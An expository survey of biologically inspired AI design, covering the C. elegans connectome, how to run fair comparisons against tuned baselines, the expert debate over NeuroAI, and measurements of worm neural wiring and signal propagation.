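# Biologically inspired AI design, from the C. elegans connectome to neuromorphic computing

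## Nervous systems, artificial networks and the levels at which one can copy the other

Biologically inspired AI design builds artificial intelligence on mechanisms that biologists have found in nervous systems. A designer might copy the map of which neurons connect to which in a worm, the way a neuron's voltage rises and decays, or the way brains keep memory where they compute. Supporters claim that the approach yields more capable or more efficient systems than standard deep learning, which trains networks of generic design by gradient descent on ordinary processors. Separately, they claim that it yields safer systems.

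Computing has borrowed from neuroscience since its beginnings. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, a short history of the field, starts with Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, whose 1943 paper on neural networks was the only work John von Neumann cited in his 1945 report on the EDVAC computer. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron learned from data by changing the strengths of its connections, an idea that drew much from Donald Hebb's account of learning at the synapse. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, credits the brain with some part in most AI breakthroughs. It also acknowledges a long history of failed attempts and attributes many of them to gaps in neuroscientists' knowledge. Together, these claims are hard to refute, because they credit biology with the successes but blame the failures on incomplete knowledge of it. Testing them requires controlled comparisons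 of particular mechanisms.

### Neurons and the signals between them

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. Input from other cells shifts the voltage across its membrane. In most nervous systems, a large enough shift sets off a brief pulse, called an action potential or spike, which runs along a fibre, the axon, towards other cells.

Neurons pass signals to other cells at synapses. *Gap junctions* (Jin, Park and colleagues, 2020) describes two main types. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases molecules called neurotransmitters into a cleft 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and receptors on the far side respond within milliseconds. The signal travels one way and can either excite the receiving cell, making it more likely to fire, or inhibit it. A gap junction is a direct channel between two cells whose membranes lie as little as 2 to 3 nanometres apart. Ions and other small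 molecules pass straight through it, often but not always in both directions. When experimenters injected current into VA5, one of the worm's motor neurons, the current in its partner AVA changed, but injecting current into AVA did not produce the same effect in VA5.

Neuromodulators act over a wider area and for longer than synaptic transmission does. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, explain that neurons can release neuropeptides and monoamines such as dopamine outside their synapses, and that these molecules can diffuse across microns and alter cells with which the releasing neuron has no synapse. A connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, usually lists synapses and leaves this signalling out.

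### Artificial units and how they learn

An artificial unit keeps very little of this. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights represent synaptic strengths. A common choice of f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without some nonlinearity, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer could. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, use the term "artificial neural network" only for such models, which take some inspiration from neuroscience but do not prioritize biological justification.

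Training adjusts the weights. The designer picks a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones, and computes its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step the other way:

Δθ = −η ∂L/∂θ

Here θ stands for the weights and biases, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose a single unit has no nonlinearity or bias, an input of 2, a weight of 0.5 and a target output of 3. It outputs 1, so the error is 2. With a loss of ½(target − output)² and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, and the next output is 1.8. With a learning rate of 1, the weight would rise to 4.5 and the output to 9, further from the target than the original output. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that the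 designer chooses before training, and a poor choice can make an otherwise good network perform poorly.

The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient for a multilayer network by carrying error information from the output back towards the input. Yang and Wang note that the algorithm is biologically unrealistic, since changing a connection in one layer requires precise information about the weights further downstream.

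In a feedforward network, signals run only from input to output. A recurrent network has loops, so its activity at each moment depends on both the new input and its own activity a moment earlier: hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b), where W and U are tables of weights. The loops give it a memory of earlier inputs. To train it, designers treat each time step as another layer and apply backpropagation as before.

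### Levels of borrowing

A designer can take something from biology at several levels, listed here roughly from the loosest copy to the closest:

- A general principle. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, follow David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's model of the visual cortex.
- A circuit motif, meaning a small pattern of connections that recurs in a nervous system. Bhattasali, Zador and Engel combined integrator and oscillator units into a network modelled on the microcircuits that repeat along the worm's body.
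- A measured wiring diagram. Schmidgall, Schuman and Parsa (2022), in *Biological Connectomes as a Representation for the Architecture of Artificial Neural Networks*, gave an artificial network the connections of the worm's motor circuit.
- Neuron dynamics. Spiking networks use units whose voltage accumulates input, leaks away over time and triggers a pulse at a threshold.
- A learning rule. *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) keeps standard network designs and searches for a biologically plausible rule to train each layer.
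- Hardware. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) runs a model of the fly's brain on a neuromorphic chip, which keeps memory beside computation and works only when events such as spikes arrive.
- Full emulation. The OpenWorm project aims to simulate all 959 cells of the worm's body, starting with the neurons and muscles that move it.

A designer can change any one of these levels without changing the others, so success at one is not evidence for another. Convolution was inspired by the visual cortex, but the networks that made it famous were trained by backpropagation, so their success is not evidence for brain-like learning rules. Similarly, a chip can run a spiking network on little power even if the network performs its task poorly.

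Schmidgall and colleagues separated two of the levels by keeping the worm's wiring fixed while changing the neuron model. They tested a plain ReLU unit, a spiking unit that adapts to steady input, and the Izhikevich model, whose equations other researchers had fitted to recordings from cortical neurons. Each version controlled Swimmer, a simulated chain of six links that pushes itself through fluid much as a worm would. The Izhikevich version began the main training run at a score of about 130, the adaptive spiking version at about 100 and the ReLU version at about 50, but all three finished close together, with the realistic models slightly ahead. Most of the final benefit therefore did not depend on realistic neurons. The same wiring did far worse than an ordinary layered network on two other tasks, controlling Half Cheetah, a running robot with two legs, and recognising handwritten digits.

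Knowing which neurons connect is also not enough to predict behaviour. In *Understanding Brains*, Marder (2015) describes a model circuit of five neurons that produces a wide variety of behaviours as the strengths of its synapses change. Three entirely different mechanisms can cause almost the same change in the circuit's activity. An emulation could therefore copy every connection correctly and still behave wrongly, or it could reproduce the animal's behaviour through a different mechanism.

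### Why a worm became the test case

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about 1 mm long, and its hermaphrodite, the common sex, has exactly 302 neurons. In a 1963 letter quoted in *Unraveling the mechanisms of synapse formation and axon regeneration*, Sydney Brenner, a geneticist in Cambridge, wrote that he wanted to "tame a small metazoan organism". *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) recounts his search for an animal that bred quickly, showed some behaviour and was small enough for an electron microscope to capture every synapse. The fruit fly had good genetics and interesting behaviour but some 100,000 neurons, and slime moulds had no neurons. Brenner's first sample of *C. elegans* gave poor images because it was a dormant larva with an impenetrable skin, so he asked his microscopist to try again with an adult. The species went from egg to egg in three and a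 half days and had the same cells in every individual. Brenner's group published its wiring diagram in 1986, the first for any animal.

The appeal for AI research is partly practical. A network of this size can be trained on a laptop, as Schmidgall and colleagues did, and because the neurons are the same from worm to worm, a designer can give each artificial unit a named counterpart. Biologists had also shown that the diagram could explain some behaviours, though others proved much harder to trace. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston used the diagram to pick out candidate touch receptors, killed those cells with a laser, and found that the worm no longer responded to a gentle stroke from an eyebrow hair. Touch cells in the head connect to the circuit for moving backwards and those in the tail to the circuit for moving forwards, which is consistent with the worm's retreat from contact.

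Copying a nervous system should be most likely to help with C. elegans, because its wiring map is so complete and some of its circuits have known functions. Success there would not show whether the method works for larger brains and harder tasks. Synapse-level maps of the adult fly brain now allow similar experiments with thousands of neurons.

### What a fair comparison needs

The first requirement is a baseline, a system of standard design tuned with as much effort as the biologically inspired one. Suppose a researcher compares a network wired like the worm's nervous system with a dense network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The accuracies below are invented.

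| Learning rate | Worm-wired network | Dense network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 84% |
| 0.01 | 86% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 79% | 85% |

A researcher might try three learning rates on the worm-wired network, choose 0.1, and then train the dense network only at 0.1 for consistency. The published accuracies would be 90% for the worm-wired network and 84% for the dense one, so the biological wiring would appear clearly better. Testing the dense network at the other two rates would have shown that it could reach 91%. Using the same rate for both networks seems fair, but the comparison favors the worm-wired network because the rate was chosen for it.

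Errors of this kind are common in mainstream machine learning. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) retested 11 optimizers, which are variants of gradient descent, for training language models. Many of the speedups that earlier work claimed over AdamW, the usual choice, came from tuning AdamW poorly. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns of a related mistake, reporting a lead from early training that later disappears. Studies of biological networks are especially prone to this mistake because built-in structure often gives a network an early lead, as it did on Swimmer.

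Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, works out how large the tuning error can get. Imagine two wirings that are equally good across the whole range of settings, and a researcher who keeps only the settings at which the first one scores well. On average the first wiring will now appear better by

σ(1 − ρ)λ

where σ is the spread of scores across settings, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ grows as the researcher becomes more selective. (The formula assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution.) With a spread of 5 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5, keeping the better half of the settings creates a false lead of 2 points, and keeping the best tenth creates one of 4.4. Tuning each wiring separately removes the bias. Liu adds a stricter condition for claims about animals, namely that the settings must also agree with physiological measurements,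 because a model may do best with values that no animal has. An engineer who only wants a better network can ignore that condition. A biologist cannot, and in Liu's models of three fly circuits some claims for the real wiring survived every form of comparison while others reversed.

An ablation removes one feature of a system and measures how much performance falls. It is useful when a design borrows several biological features at once and only some of them may matter. *Parallelized Hierarchical Connectome* (2026) reports an ablation of a spiking network with five biological constraints. Removing Dale's law, which in such models makes each neuron either excitatory or inhibitory, lowered accuracy by an average of 7.4 percentage points over six datasets. Most of that average came from drops of 21.1 and 10.8 points on two datasets. Removing short-term plasticity, by which a synapse's strength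 varies with its recent use, raised accuracy on three datasets, by up to 4.2 points. Each reduced network kept the hyperparameters already selected for its dataset. If those settings suited the full network best, the ablation has the same flaw as the table above and may overstate what each constraint contributes.

Researchers cannot test a whole wiring diagram by ablation, since a network without connections computes nothing, so they scramble the wiring instead. The scrambled copy, called a null model, keeps chosen properties of the original. If the real network outperforms it, researchers attribute the advantage to something that the scrambling destroyed. A degree-preserving null, for instance, keeps each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections and changes only which partners they lead to. The choice of null can decide the outcome. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity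 in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, first found that a fly-based network beat a random one early in training. The lead fell to almost nothing once both networks started from the same random weights and the null preserved degree, although the test covered no more than ten training steps. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) found that the result of a comparison also depended on how the null treated the connections where sensory input enters and motor output leaves.

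### Capability and safety as separate questions

Researchers have so far measured only capability and efficiency in these examples, through scores, speed of learning and energy use. To assess safety, they would need to test how a system behaves when its inputs are noisy or when an attacker has altered them to cause errors, and whether people can predict its behaviour, inspect its workings and correct it.

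Published work often conflates the two. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest in their discussion that connectomes "may lead to more robust and resilient neural systems", but their experiments measured only task performance. Even a direct robustness test needs the controls described above. A network whose accuracy falls from 60% to 55% under noise loses less than one that falls from 95% to 80%, but it is less accurate both with and without noise.

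## Arguments and expert opinion for and against designing AI from biology

Supporters of biologically inspired AI have made their case in several joint papers. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and three colleagues published *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* in 2017. A larger group, including the neuroscientist Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, published the white paper *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* in 2022. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) held a workshop on the subject for about seventy researchers and programme managers. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues published the full workshop report, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, in January 2026. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) then turned it into a shorter position paper with the same title, whose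 current draft dates from 1 October. The arguments in these papers are mostly about capability and efficiency, since the safety arguments depend on separate premises.

### The case for copying brains

The simplest argument for designing AI from biology is that the brain is an existence proof. Humans and some animals are intelligent, and their intelligence comes from a physical organ, so a physical mechanism for general intelligence must exist. No other system has general intelligence beyond dispute, so supporters conclude that engineers should look for the mechanism in the brain. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) make the point cautiously in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, writing that the brain is "not necessarily the ceiling of intelligence" but is the only example that everyone accepts, which makes it a natural reference point for evaluating models.

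A complete copy of a brain and body ought to work, but the existence proof doesn't show which features a designer could leave out. Fellous and colleagues observe that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body, and hypothesise that general intelligence requires one. But every agreed example also has blood and a metabolism, which few people would call requirements.

Supporters also point to the brain's efficiency. In *The co-evolution of neuroscience and AI*, Huckins's report on an October 2024 Stanford panel, the computer scientist James Landay notes that a brain runs on 20 watts and asks whether engineers could learn new algorithms from it. The physicist Surya Ganguli adds that people seek out information they lack, for instance by asking questions, while language models absorb large amounts of repetitive web text. This argument holds only if the brain's efficiency comes from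 mechanisms that engineers can transfer to machines, rather than from its biological materials or what a person has already learned.

Zador's own argument, from *A critique of pure learning* (2019), concerns what animals can do before they have learned anything. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most 2 bits, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with perhaps 1,000 synapses each. Picking out one partner from 10¹¹ candidates takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take

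10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must instead contain compact rules for growing a brain. Since many animals walk or hunt soon after birth, those rules must produce circuits that work with little practice. Zador concludes that AI researchers rely too heavily on learning and should look for better starting structure. Zador and colleagues propose replacing a network's random initial weights with ones that a compact growth program generates, and they place this goal five to ten years away.

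The calculation is convincing about genomes, but it doesn't settle whether machines need the same innate structure. If evolution was a long training process, training a network on an enormous dataset may serve the same purpose. It would then be fairer to compare a newborn animal with a pretrained network than with one that has random weights.

The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for *C. elegans*. Its genome has about 100 million letters, or 200 million bits. Listing the partners at some 7,000 synapses among 302 neurons takes fewer than 60,000 bits, so the genome could hold that list more than 3,000 times. Zador's argument therefore gives little support to copying a worm's connectome, which supplies one finished circuit but none of the rules for growing it.

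### The case against

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known objection in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that building researchers' own understanding of a problem into a system helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off and a general method that can use more computation overtakes the handcrafted one. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs built around human strategy. Ankit Patel, a neuroscience and engineering researcher at Baylor College of Medicine and Rice University, cited the essay at a March 2024 workshop. According to the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), he said that building powerful models now takes only more data and processing power, not insight from neuroscience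 experiments.

Sutton's lesson is a stronger argument against some kinds of borrowing from biology than others. He objected to building in knowledge of a particular domain, so a general learning rule taken from the brain could pass his test if it improved with more computation. In computer vision, one of his examples, the winning method was the convolutional network, which has biological roots. His argument applies more strongly to copying a worm's motor circuit, since the early lead that Schmidgall and colleagues saw on Swimmer didn't carry over to their other tasks.

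One reply is that a method could lose because it runs poorly on the available chips. Jason Eshraghian, a neuromorphic engineer who took part in the NSF workshop, writes in his signed statement that good ideas from neuroscience "get lost because they don't map onto GPUs", the graphics processors that train most AI. That is possible, but defenders of any losing method could make the same excuse. Tobi Delbruck, who has spent decades building neuromorphic sensors and hardware, instead writes that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back" while digital chips kept improving.

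Critics also point to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which became easier to train by dropping recurrence, a feature of the brain. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes how it replaced recurrent networks, which resemble the brain more closely. In a recurrent network, the error signal must travel back through every time step during training. If it shrinks by a tenth at each step, only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, remains after 100 steps, and the network barely learns from early inputs. A transformer avoids this chain of steps by taking in the whole sequence at once, with each word tagged by its position. It carries no internal state from one moment to the next, so it continues a text by adding its own output to the input.

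Another objection is that machines never faced the evolutionary or biophysical limits that shaped the brain. Patel suggested that this is why the brain's specific architectural patterns rarely turn up in AI. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on the food an animal can find, but a data centre has neither limit. The objection is weaker for a walking robot than for a language model, because robots share some of the brain's physical limits. Fellous and colleagues list limited wiring space, energy use, heat and signal delays among the constraints that are unavoidable in robots but often left out of simulations.

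Opponents of designing AI from biology often say that engineers didn't need to copy birds to build planes. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* answers that aeronautical engineers don't aim at "bird-level" flight, whereas AI researchers do aim at human-level intelligence. But two systems can reach the same level by different means, as a calculator and a schoolchild do at arithmetic. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, a blog post about the white paper, gives a stronger reply, that engineers could abandon flapping wings because the theory of aerodynamics covered both birds and planes, and no comparable theory of intelligence exists. The post concluded that pursuing human-level AI through benchmarks, trial and error and more computing power was "a fool's errand". Zador and colleagues now acknowledge that language models pass professional examinations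 and solve open problems in mathematics. Engineers have evidently made a lot of progress without such a theory, though people still dispute how close the results are to human intelligence.

Dan Yamins, a Stanford researcher in psychology and computer science, drew a milder conclusion on the panel that Huckins describes. He argued that artificial systems can work well without modelling biological ones, so the two fields can develop independently, and that neuroscience remains essential for treating brain disease. Patel said that grant reviewers should be sceptical when neuroscientists promise that an experiment will advance AI, and should hold such proposals to a higher standard. He still agreed that a better account of the inductive biases humans have evolved would help AI, and that the brain's ability to learn from few examples deserves study.

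### What earlier AI took from neuroscience

Both sides appeal to history. Zador and colleagues open by stating that "the major leaps in artificial intelligence (AI) share a common origin: neuroscience." In 2017, Hassabis and his co-authors had distinguished between cases where neuroscience suggests a new algorithm and cases where it supports an existing one because researchers discover something similar in the brain. Only the first kind supports the claim that borrowing from neuroscience produces advances, and the history of AI includes both.

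Convolution is the clearest case of direct borrowing. Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges in one small patch of the visual field, and others that tolerate a shift in the edge's position. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with alternating layers modelled on the two cell types, and LeCun's group trained a related design by backpropagation in 1989. Engineers added the requirement that the filter have exactly the same weights at every position, but there is no known mechanism by which real synapses could do this. Even for convolutional networks, some claims about biological origins are loose. Fellous and colleagues trace max pooling, the step that keeps only the strongest response in a neighbourhood, to the shift-tolerant cells, while The Transmitter traces it to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours.

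Reinforcement learning came mainly from the psychology of animal conditioning. Sutton and Andrew Barto developed an algorithm that learns from the error in a prediction of reward:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the total reward predicted from the previous situation, V(s′) is the prediction from the new one, and γ discounts later rewards. An unexpected reward makes δ positive, and a missing one makes it negative. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in much the same pattern. This was an important discovery about brains, but the algorithm already existed. In 2020 a DeepMind group found signs that dopamine neurons use a method that predicts a whole range of possible rewards. AI researchers had introduced that method a few years earlier. Zador and colleagues nevertheless list this work among "neuroscience-inspired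 ideas".

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. The Transmitter pairs it with synaptic failure, the tendency of real synapses to miss some signals. Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues gave another motivation, from evolutionary theory, in their 2014 paper on the method. They compared dropout to sexual reproduction, which breaks up groups of genes that work well only in combination.

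The disagreement is greatest over attention, the central operation of a transformer. For every pair of words, the network calculates a score for how strongly one should draw on the other:

sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ)

The vectors xᵢ and xⱼ represent the two words, and Q and K are tables of trained weights. Zador and colleagues trace attention to how the cortex gives more processing to relevant inputs, and cite a 1985 study of visual cortex. The Transmitter replies that attention in cognitive neuroscience means adjusting processing according to expectation or choice, which this formula doesn't do. The transformer's attention also multiplies one set of activity by another, instead of by a stored weight, and this is awkward to implement with neurons. The 2015 paper that made the mechanism popular was about translation, where engineers had long needed to match words in one language with words in another.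 Fellous and colleagues, who favour the biological reading, still call the transformer's version "rather abstract".

Of these four methods, only convolution clearly began with recordings from neurons. It is an important success, but a list of successes can't show how often borrowing from neuroscience works, because nobody has counted the ideas that engineers tried and dropped.

### The three claimed gaps in 2026

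Zador and colleagues accept that scaling "may well continue to produce gains", but argue that scaling alone is unlikely to fix three weaknesses: AI systems interact poorly with the physical world, learn in a limited and brittle way, and use too much energy and data.

The physical gap has narrowed more in movement than in handling objects. The position paper cites learned controllers that walk over natural terrain and others that race drones at champion level. Engineers trained these controllers with reinforcement learning and did not need to imitate brain circuits more closely. Household work remains much harder. According to the paper, no existing system could make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the most capable robot in a typical home is a vacuum cleaner. The paper describes no trial of current robots on such a task, so the size of the remaining gap is hard to judge. The 2022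 white paper proposed an "embodied Turing test" as a possible measure, which would test whether an artificial animal can match the skills of a living one.

As part of their proposed remedy, Zador and colleagues recommend designing a robot's body and controller together, with springs that store energy and skin as rich in sensors as a human fingertip, which has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre. A standard network could control such a body, so a better robot built this way wouldn't by itself be evidence for brain-like computation.

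Supporters changed how they described the learning gap during 2026. In January, Fellous and colleagues wrote that AI models remained fragile on many cognitive tasks and struggled with small changes that don't trouble humans. By October, the position paper, which shares several authors with the January report, called leading language models "impressively robust" within language and described brittleness mainly as a problem for self-driving cars, robots and industrial monitoring. Models have also improved greatly this year on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test adaptation to unfamiliar rules.

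The position paper's claim that a language model has "no internal signal" when it invents an answer is too strong. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large models could often estimate whether they could answer a question correctly. The signal exists but is unreliable, since those estimates were imperfect and models still state falsehoods confidently.

This gap has narrowed least in learning after deployment. Most systems keep the same weights once training ends. Developers compensate by letting a model retrieve documents, use software tools or read inputs that now run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Zador and colleagues call these "workarounds" because none of them lets the model keep updating what it knows. A stored note may be enough for an assistant that has to remember a customer's address, but is less likely to be enough for a robot that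 has to learn a new physical skill.

In mammals, the hippocampus records single episodes quickly, and the neocortex learns slowly across many of them, partly as the brain replays memories during sleep. Keeping these processes separate helps the animal learn new things without overwriting old ones. The reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns has a similar division. It acts in about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to take part. If new glasses make the reflex inaccurate, the cerebellum corrects it over hours or days, and a faster circuit then carries out the corrected version. These observations explain how animals combine stability with learning, but to show that the arrangement helps a machine, researchers would still have to compare it with a well-tuned system that handles memory differently.

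The two sides disagree least about the efficiency gap between brains and computers, though the usual illustration of it is misleading. Zador and colleagues compare the 50 gigawatt-hours they estimate for training a leading language model with the brain's 20 watts, but the first figure is a total amount of energy and the second is a rate of use. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years, so the energy used in training could power about 14,000 brains for that long. The difference is still very large, but one training run produces a model that millions of people can use, and the figure for the brain leaves out the evolution that shaped it. Determining how much energy a brain-like design saves requires measuring the same task on brain-like and conventional hardware.

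The position paper's comparison of data also needs correcting. It contrasts a child who learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples with a language model that needs "effectively the entire internet". But the child has spent months or years looking at other things before she meets those dogs, and a pretrained network can also learn a new category from a few examples. Language models do still read far more text over a whole course of training than any person hears or reads. Patel, who is sceptical of most of the programme, considers this difference worth investigating, so data efficiency is the gap with the broadest support.

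### What expert opinion can establish

Specialists can judge which problems remain unsolved and which ideas are ready for testing. They are less able to predict whether a particular mechanism will beat a well-tuned standard network, because usually nobody has run the comparison.

Expert opinion also depends on who is asked. Most participants in the NSF workshop already worked on some connection between brains and machines, so their agreement that the connection is valuable is a poor guide to opinion across AI. Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed language-processing researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). About 17% thought that scaling could solve practically any important problem in the field, while about 60% expected linguistics or cognitive science to inspire at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030. Their sample was broader than the workshop's, but the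 question wasn't about neuroscience, and they ran the survey before ChatGPT was released.

Both sides have interests at stake. Zador and colleagues urge governments, universities and other funders to invest in training NeuroAI researchers, while companies with billions of dollars in conventional data centres have the opposite incentive. Patel's testimony is somewhat more credible because he argued against easier funding for his own field, although he could still be wrong.

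The most informative part of the workshop report may be the analyses of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, which Fellous and colleagues print as appendices. Under strengths, the participants claim today's AI as the "previous generation of NeuroAI". Under weaknesses, they list a lack of theorems and guarantees and "not enough 'success stories' (or not visible enough)". These entries are consistent only if the field counts deep learning as its own success and has had few since. Yet Yulia Sandamirskaya, who compiled the main analysis, writes in her signed statement that the current approach "sidesteps almost everything interesting about the brain", which makes it odd to count deep learning as a success for NeuroAI. A separate analysis by students and postdoctoral researchers lists weaknesses such as divided university departments and too little training in ethics, but nothing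 about whether the methods work.

The participants' signed statements also show little agreement on what to copy. Blake Richards, of McGill University, looks for principles that any intelligent system must follow, much as birds and planes both depend on lift. Ali Minai, of the University of Cincinnati, wants designers to build in specialised structure of the kind evolution produced, because generic networks need so much data to learn such structure. Christopher Kanan, of the University of Rochester, emphasises continual learning and predicts that the first genuinely human-like AI systems will appear by the mid-2030s and won't be language models.

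Brad Aimone, who works on neuromorphic computing at Sandia National Laboratories, writes that for too long researchers in his field could take "toy ideas" about cognition and find some justification for them in the brain, because nobody had measured it well enough to prove them wrong. He argues that complete connectomes and better recordings of neural activity now make it possible to "falsify the bad ideas and throw them out".

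## What has been measured in the worm's nervous system

Researchers have stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others respond. Comparing these recordings with the connectome gives the best available estimate of how much a wiring map can explain.

### Tracing the wiring

White, Southgate and colleagues (1986), in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, cut worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick and photographed them with an electron microscope. They followed each neuron's fibres through about 8,000 prints, labelling the fibres in each one and listing every synapse. Since they traced the cells on both sides of a synapse, each synapse should have appeared on two lists, and they rechecked any that appeared on only one. White had hoped to trace the fibres by computer, but as Emmons recounts, the machine had 64 kilobytes of memory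 and never worked well enough, so he and Eileen Southgate marked the prints by hand with coloured pens. The project took 15 years.

White and colleagues sorted the neurons into 118 classes and counted about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. No series of slices covered the whole nervous system, so they built their map by joining four overlapping series from different worms and used a fifth as a check. One of the four came from a male and supplied a stretch of the body that they hadn't reconstructed in a hermaphrodite.

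In *Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes*, Cook, Jarrell and colleagues (2019) also covered the male, which has 385 neurons, and re-annotated the old hermaphrodite prints. They found that the earlier team had confused the fibres of two neurons, DVB and PVT, and switched the left and right members of another pair partway along the body. Three classes of neurons thought to be interneurons, which pass signals between other neurons, turned out to be motor neurons, which drive muscles.

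These revisions matter to anyone who builds a network from the map. *Communities in C. elegans connectome through the prism of non-backtracking walks* counts 2,990 connections in an earlier version of the hermaphrodite map and 6,334 in the version by Cook and colleagues, though both cover the same 302 neurons. Two research groups could therefore both base their networks on the worm's wiring, yet one network could permit about twice as many connections as the other.

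### Differences between individual worms

Hermaphrodites all have the same neurons, but the connections between those neurons vary from worm to worm. Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, reconstructed the brains of eight genetically identical hermaphrodites, six larvae and two adults. The brain had about 1,300 chemical synapses at hatching and about 8,000 in adulthood. Its fibres kept their shapes and relative positions as they grew, and most new synapses formed where two cells already touched. Cells with a larger area of contact at hatching were more likely to form a new connection there.

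About 43% of the connections between cells were variable, meaning they were not conserved across animals, but they contained only 16% of the synapses. In adults, variable connections averaged 1.4 synapses, compared with 6.6 for stable ones. The worms shared most of their strong connections and differed mainly in weak ones. A designer who records only whether two neurons connect would treat strong and weak connections alike. The outputs of motor neurons varied least, and those of neurons that release neuromodulators varied most. Witvliet and colleagues only partly annotated gap junctions, so these percentages describe chemical synapses and could change if all gap junctions were included.

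### What the map leaves out

An electron micrograph can show that two neurons meet at a synapse, but a model of their activity needs several other facts:

- Whether the synapse excites or inhibits. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* notes that electrical recordings to settle the question are still lacking. Modellers commonly assume that the 26 neurons that release the transmitter GABA are inhibitory.
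- How strong the synapse is. The number of synapses between two cells is a rough guide, but strength also depends on the receptors present and can change with experience.
- How each neuron responds to its input, including how quickly its activity rises and fades. The worm was too small for White and colleagues to record from its neurons, so they looked for clues in *Ascaris*, a 10-centimetre parasite with remarkably similar motor neurons.
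- Which signals travel outside synapses, and which neurons have receptors for them.

Researchers can use gene activity to predict whether some connections excite or inhibit the receiving neuron. The neuron SAAD releases acetylcholine, which often excites other cells, but its partner OLL makes a receptor that lets in chloride in response to acetylcholine. Biologists therefore predicted that SAAD inhibits OLL, and later recordings confirmed it. The same reasoning fails for the connection from AFD to AIY. AFD can inhibit AIY through glutamate, but it also releases a neuropeptide, and the overall effect is to excite AIY.

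A network of two neurons is enough to show why the sign matters. Suppose that neuron A makes four synapses onto neuron B. A's activity, a, is 1 when the worm smells a certain odour and 0 otherwise. B's activity is

b = 0.5 + wa

where w is the weight of the connection. The worm crawls forwards if b is above 0.5, backwards if b is below 0.5, and stays still if b equals 0.5. If the synapses excite B and w is 0.4, the odour raises b to 0.9 and the worm moves forwards. If they inhibit B and w is −0.4, the odour lowers b to 0.1 and the worm backs away. The connectome would be identical in both cases, with four synapses from A to B.

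A sign can also change how a loop behaves. Suppose now that B copies A's activity and sends it back with weight v, while A receives an outside signal s. A's activity then settles where a = s + va, or

a = s / (1 − v)

The loop doubles the signal when v = 0.5 and reduces it to two thirds when v = −0.5. A circuit with ten connections of unknown sign has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, before a modeller considers the strengths of those connections.

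### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured these effects directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons produced two extra proteins. One activated the cell under purple light, and the other changed its fluorescence with the cell's calcium level, which rises with activity. Every 30 seconds, the team aimed a laser at one neuron for a fraction of a second and recorded the responses of the others. They repeated this in 113 animals, for up to 40 minutes each, and measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

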